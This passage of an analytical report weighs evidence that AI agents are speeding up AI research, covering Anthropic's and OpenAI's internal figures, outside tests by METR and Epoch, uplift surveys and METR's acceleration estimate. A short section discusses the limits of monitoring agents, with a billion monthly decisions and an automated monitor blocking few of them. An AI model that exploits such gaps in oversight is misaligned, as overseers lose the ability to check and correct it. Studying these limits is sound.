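Neither curve shows when agents will work alone, because "AI leads" still includes a human supervisor. The remaining tasks may also be harder to hand over than the first ones were. If agents took over coding early because tests can check the code, progress on coding is weak evidence about how soon they will choose research problems.

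Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents working at the same time in August and analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. If that many agents ran all month and made all of these decisions, each averaged about one decision every 80 seconds. They were probably busy, but these counts don't measure how much of their work was useful.

The volume limits how closely people can supervise agents. A person who read one decision per second for eight hours a day would need about 35,000 working days to read a billion. People can therefore check only results or a tiny sample of decisions, and have to leave the rest to software. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. As 杨 points out, this is not an error rate, since the system may miss bad decisions and block harmless ones.

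Computing use gives a rough idea of what the agents work on. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the computing for the AI-driven part of that research. Agents' work was therefore tilted more towards safety than the research as a whole, though one week is a short sample.

Outsiders can't yet recalculate these numbers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such access. METR saw a great deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

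### OpenAI's figures by task

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The estimated rates rose, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
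| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months. Agents finish 35 percent of the tasks in the longer group, but would finish only 21 percent (0.46²) if each were equivalent to two independent tasks from the shorter group. The difference may arise because agents can correct early mistakes later in a task, or because researchers hand over long tasks only when they suit an agent.

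If the success rate kept falling in the same proportion each time task length doubled, agents would finish a 24-hour task about 20 percent of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because it extends the pattern well beyond the two groups. It is consistent with OpenAI's statement in September that its automated research intern can carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, since a system that can do some of these tasks may still fail at most of them.

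The rates also differ by type of work. OpenAI estimates success at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This code has to be correct and fast on particular machines, which probably makes it harder to finish without help.

The 79 percent figure may overstate how much of monitoring is automated. Most runs are healthy most of the time, so an agent that always reports "no problem" will usually be right. If 75 percent of monitoring tasks involved a healthy run and the agent handled all of those correctly, it would reach 79 percent overall by catching only 16 percent of the real faults. OpenAI's agents may be much better than that, but a team needs to know their success rate on faulty runs before relying on them.

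The 25 percent, in contrast, may make agents look worse than they are, because OpenAI counts only tasks that agents complete without human help. TechRadar, which published Udinmwen's article, summarizes the result as agents failing 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks. That 75 percent can include tasks on which an engineer corrected the agent once and still saved a day of work. The figures help in deciding where an agent can work alone, but they understate how much it can contribute under supervision.

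### Tests by outside organisations

METR measures what a model can do by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or a doubling every four months. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

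These horizons are much longer than OpenAI's figures suggest. Even in October, agents at OpenAI finished just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which puts their horizon in daily research at perhaps two or three hours. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Part of the gap probably arises because tests come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while an agent at work often has to find out what a colleague wants. A researcher may also step in when the agent would have succeeded alone. A 12-hour horizon on a test therefore doesn't mean that people can hand over half of their 12-hour tasks to agents.

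In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update of METR's results on publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

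In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI models. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The evaluation task is more relevant here because designing evaluations is part of AI development. It also involves more than taste, since a useful design has to measure something new and be practical to run. Only METR's staff judged the designs, but differences in opinion alone would not easily explain why they found none useful.

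Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation for the gap. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer. It is harder to apply when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thinks much more work is needed to understand them.

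In the first round of a test based on its own employees' work, Epoch AI had six models attempt 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 percent of the requirements on a detailed list. In an earlier attempt, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, which failed at every task. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models on Epoch's general index of capabilities, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra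 at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

The 65 percent score measures the share of requirements that agents met, not the share of Epoch's work they could do. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may need an hour of corrections, or it may contain a basic mistake that forces an employee to start again. The report's value depends on how long it takes to fix, which the score doesn't measure. The score also comes from only eleven tasks, and Epoch does research and publishing rather than training large models.

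Owen and Bye's test was closer to AI development. Agents achieved at most 15 percent of the gain from a human-designed training method, even with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

These results are compatible with the developers' high figures. When a researcher finishes an incomplete analysis by Claude, Anthropic can count the work as a collaboration, while Epoch would count Claude's analysis as falling short. Company researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, supply missing context and try again when the first attempt fails. They may also use stronger models than outsiders can test. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that the companies have unreleased models and use far more computing than the public.

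The outside tests are therefore better evidence of what an agent can finish alone, while the internal figures are better evidence of how widely people use agents. A team deciding whether to remove a human check should rely more on the outside tests and on its own records of how often the check finds a problem.

### The evidence for each task

No developer reports figures for every stage of an experiment in the same unit. The table therefore draws on different kinds of evidence, and its percentages can't be compared across rows.

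| Task | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | In Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing | Eight tasks, and people had already chosen the research problem |
| Launch | In Deep Researcher Agent, a dry run found errors in 18 percent of planned experiments, and fewer than 3 percent of runs that passed it later crashed | One system, and a run can finish without crashing and still test the wrong thing |
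| Monitoring | EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimate of 79 percent success without human help | Healthy runs can raise the rate, so it doesn't show how many faults agents catch |
| Diagnosis | GPT-6 Astra solved 78 percent of 41 real research bugs at OpenAI | One company's bugs, all of which researchers had already solved |
| Analysis | In Shi and colleagues' test, only 16 to 29 percent of the experiments that agents called improvements had beaten the best earlier result | Two kinds of task, one of them with very noisy results |
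| Choice of direction | The best model agreed with safety researchers on 60 percent of pairs of proposals, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers; METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America | Both rely on experts' opinions, and nobody carried out the rejected ideas to see whether they would have worked |

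## Whether agents speed up AI development

A company can hand agents a large share of its work and still finish its projects only a little sooner, because the remaining parts take as long as before. Suppose that p is the share of a project's original time that agents speed up, and that those parts become s times as fast. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, a relation that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If agents do 40 percent of the work in no time at all, the other 60 percent still limits the speed-up to 1/0.6, or 1.67. If they do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6.

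These examples leave out the time spent reviewing agents' output and waiting for compute. The table adds both to a hypothetical project with 100 hours of human work.

| Case | Hours before | Hours with agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of the work takes no time | 100 | 60 | 1.67 |
| 80 percent of the work goes ten times as fast | 100 | 28 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus 100 hours of waiting for training runs | 200 | 128 | 1.6 |
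| The same, plus 12 hours of reviewing the agents' work | 200 | 140 | 1.4 |

Waiting slows a single project more than it slows a researcher, who can work on something else during a run. Agents can also shorten the wait by making training code faster, as they did in Anthropic's test with small models. A company can't use its share of AI-written code as p, because p is based on the time tasks took before agents, and much of the new code is for work that nobody did then.

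Claims about speed-ups also refer to different quantities. Uplift is the factor by which a person's output rises when they use AI. The pace of a company's research depends on computing as well as people, so it usually rises by a smaller factor. The rate at which the company's models improve also depends on how much computing it uses to train them.

### What people report about themselves

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

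METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more useful work a person delivered. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but the project may hardly benefit. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

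METR gives several reasons to distrust even the lower figures. In its early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

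Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but METR suspects that respondents to such surveys also count tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. An earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was even weaker. METR (2026) criticised its sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work, which seems sensible, since a manager sees what a team delivers and not how quickly it finished each piece.

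### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that it nevertheless implies an uplift of more than 2. In Kwa's simplest model, research output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

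Amdahl's law would allow at most a factor of 2 here, because it assumes that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions. Kwa lets one partly replace the other. A researcher might, for instance, run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run. A more general formula covers both assumptions:

U = (β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)).

Here U is the uplift, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily code replaces other work. The formula becomes Amdahl's law when σ = 0 and approaches Kwa's simplest model as σ approaches 1. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g or σ, but only certain combinations of the two can produce an eightfold rise in code.

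| σ | Coding speed needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because the two unknowns, how easily code replaces other work and how much faster coding has become, offset each other. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a modest gain in coding speed is enough to explain the rise in code output. If it doesn't, coding must have become enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. Fixed proportions (σ = 0) are impossible in this model because researchers would then have no use for more than twice as much code.

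All of this assumes that a new line of code is as useful as an old one. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess is that today's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, in which case useful output has grown by a factor of only 4.4. Given that figure, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Researchers may also write a lot of code that is of little use, or spend extra time coding because they enjoy it. A reader of Kwa's LessWrong post described a similar experience in product development, where a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

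The result also depends on β, which Kwa admits is uncertain. If researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time coding, eight times as much code implies an uplift of 1.9, and 4.4 times as much implies 1.6. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the argument. The argument makes an uplift below 1.5 hard to believe, but it doesn't establish one above 2.

Even an uplift of 2.83 would not double the pace of research. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. On that assumption, research would be 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This would explain how Anthropic could report large individual gains in April 2026 and still describe its overall acceleration as well short of a doubling.

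### Experiments with and without AI

Random assignment avoids the need to ask people what they would have done without AI. In METR's experiment from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent, but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The result shows that self-reports can be misleading, but the tools are too old for it to show how agents affect developers' speed now.

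METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For developers who had taken part before, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For new participants, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, and the confidence interval also included zero.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed the tasks where they expected AI to help most. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The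 true gain was therefore probably larger than the measured one, but the difference can't be estimated from these data.

A newer design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

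This is good evidence that one generation of models can make a large difference to a piece of AI development. But it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with a clear numerical target, the kind of work agents do best. And if the project then had to wait for GPUs, people with the better model may have saved 3.6 hours without their employer's next model arriving any sooner.

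Companies can also compare staff who adopt agents with staff who don't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They merged more code changes per day than expected from the histories of adopters and non-adopters, and the gain lasted until the end of April. An earlier study of the coding tool Cursor found that its benefit faded within months. The Microsoft result makes it less likely that such gains come only from initial enthusiasm, but early adopters may differ from other engineers in ways the comparison can't account for.

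### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to the model for all customers. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment, since no developer had chosen its timing.

Hua followed 297 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. A further 8,908 developers, who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, served as the comparison group. The outcome was the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that someone merged into the project within seven days. The method subtracts any change in the comparison group from the change among Fable 5 users:

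effect = (users with Fable 5 − users without it) − (comparison group then − comparison group during the suspension).

During the suspension, most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Access to Fable 5 raised their merge rate by only an estimated 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Across five upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more pull requests per week than those who didn't (−4.9 to +10.2).

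The merge rate had little room to rise, because developers who were about to switch already merged 94.5 percent of their pull requests in the week before an upgrade. In a sample of pull requests from the suspension study, the developer who wrote the pull request had also merged it in 95 percent of cases, and nobody else had approved it in 90 percent. A merge therefore shows that a developer considered the work finished, but not how good it was or how long it took. Because the overall rate was already so high, Hua also looked at merges within an hour and at developers with some unmerged work, and again found no clear change.

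The weekly count has no such ceiling and is the more informative result, but its interval is wide enough to include a gain of 10 percent per upgrade. Five such gains would compound to 61 percent. An effect is also harder to detect because, after Fable 5 returned, the model was named again in only about 27 percent of the pull requests from its former users.

Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do. That would also explain the contrast with METR's pilot, where everyone worked on a problem with plenty of room for improvement. If so, a better model speeds up an AI development team mainly when the team has work the old model couldn't do well. Anthropic's researchers probably have more of that work than the average GitHub user, so Hua's result is only weak direct evidence about them.

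### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of this evidence concerns people or tasks. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis but paid it nothing. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

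The published estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results in one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
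| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. METR concludes overall that the speedup is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The figure for all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

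METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI, possibly including new training methods, probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better method can therefore speed up progress without help from agents.

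The 80 percent figure is the weakest in the assessment because readers can't see the evidence for it. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information. Its redactions cover most of what METR found most informative, and they include intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. METR reports that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

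Two other facts affect how much to trust the result, though neither is a sign of bias towards a high figure. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving capabilities. One member of the METR team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's staff had little to gain from exaggerating, and according to Mowshowitz they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

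There is fairly good public evidence that benchmark scores have been rising faster, but the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends on METR's judgement. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks wider abilities. METR found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

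### The threshold of twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign. As Cotra (2026) summarises the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it sees capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

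In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version that METR read was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though a factor above 2 also seemed plausible to the company. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

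METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, so a sharp limit gives the company a lot of discretion over when to report reaching it.

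Anthropic said in a securities filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met it. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

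### The case for further acceleration

Better models speed up the research that produces the next models. If each round strengthens the next, the pace should keep rising. Lorica and Mowshowitz report that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger uplift for researchers. Their work mainly improves algorithms, and progress also comes from larger training runs, which agents don't directly speed up. Finding better algorithms in turn takes computing for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. As a rough formula,

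overall pace = (1 − w) + w√L,

where w is the share of past progress that came from better algorithms and L is the labour uplift. For the pace to double, L has to be about 6 if w is two thirds, and 9 if w is one half. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. It rises to around 10 after allowing for the fact that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the same pace takes ever more work. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put their current uplift at about 12.

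The agreement between 10 and 12 is less reassuring than it looks, because self-reports have often been inaccurate. Putting Kwa's spring estimate of 2.5 into the same formula gives an overall pace of only 1.3 to 1.4. So either uplift rose very steeply between spring and autumn, or the formula is wrong, or AI contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes. Stronger internal models make a steep rise possible. But under Amdahl's law, an uplift of 10 would also mean that the work agents don't speed up used to take at most a tenth of researchers' time.

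Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further, and still gives a date before the end of 2027.

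These methods don't independently support one another, since most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports. The forecasters' model had also given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 by November. A surprise that large is a reason to revise the model, but also to ask whether the estimate is too high.

### Computing, judgement and work that is hard to check

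Computing is the most concrete limit. In Cotra's formula, more labour always helps, because researchers can partly make up for scarce computing by choosing better experiments. Agents seem able to do this, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best experts in Sherburn's test with less than half the computing. But if some questions can only be settled by large runs, extra labour will eventually only make the wait for GPUs longer. Anthropic says that chip production, the growth of power grids or the capacity of connections between chips could limit progress. However, the supply of computing can grow, and Kwa assumes that it triples every year, which by itself would raise research input by about 1.6 times a year.

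People also have to review what agents produce. At Anthropic, review could become the main bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company could relieve this by having agents review each other's work, but more errors would then go undetected and slow work down later.

Judgement may be harder for agents to supply. METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thinks it unlikely that it can fully automate AI research and development. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In Hong's test at Epoch AI, no model met the standard for an employee. Because reinforcement learning depends on scoring, abilities that are hard to score may continue to improve more slowly. AECI would not reveal this gap, because its tasks have clear answers.

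Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. The company argues that decisions about direction, even if people kept all of them, make up only a single-digit percentage of the work. Under Amdahl's law, the possible speedup depends heavily on that estimate. If direction takes 9 percent of researchers' original time, their work could become up to 11 times as fast. If judging results, rejecting dead ends and reviewing code bring the human share to 40 percent, the limit is 2.5 times.

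Data from 2027 should help decide between these views. If labour has been the main constraint, Anthropic's models should improve at well over twice the old rate as agents take on more of the work. If computing power or judgement is the constraint, the rate should level off, or fall as the easy improvements run out, even while the agents' share of the work keeps growing. AECI may not show the difference, however, because models already score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, and an index made of tests that are too easy levels off even if models keep improving.
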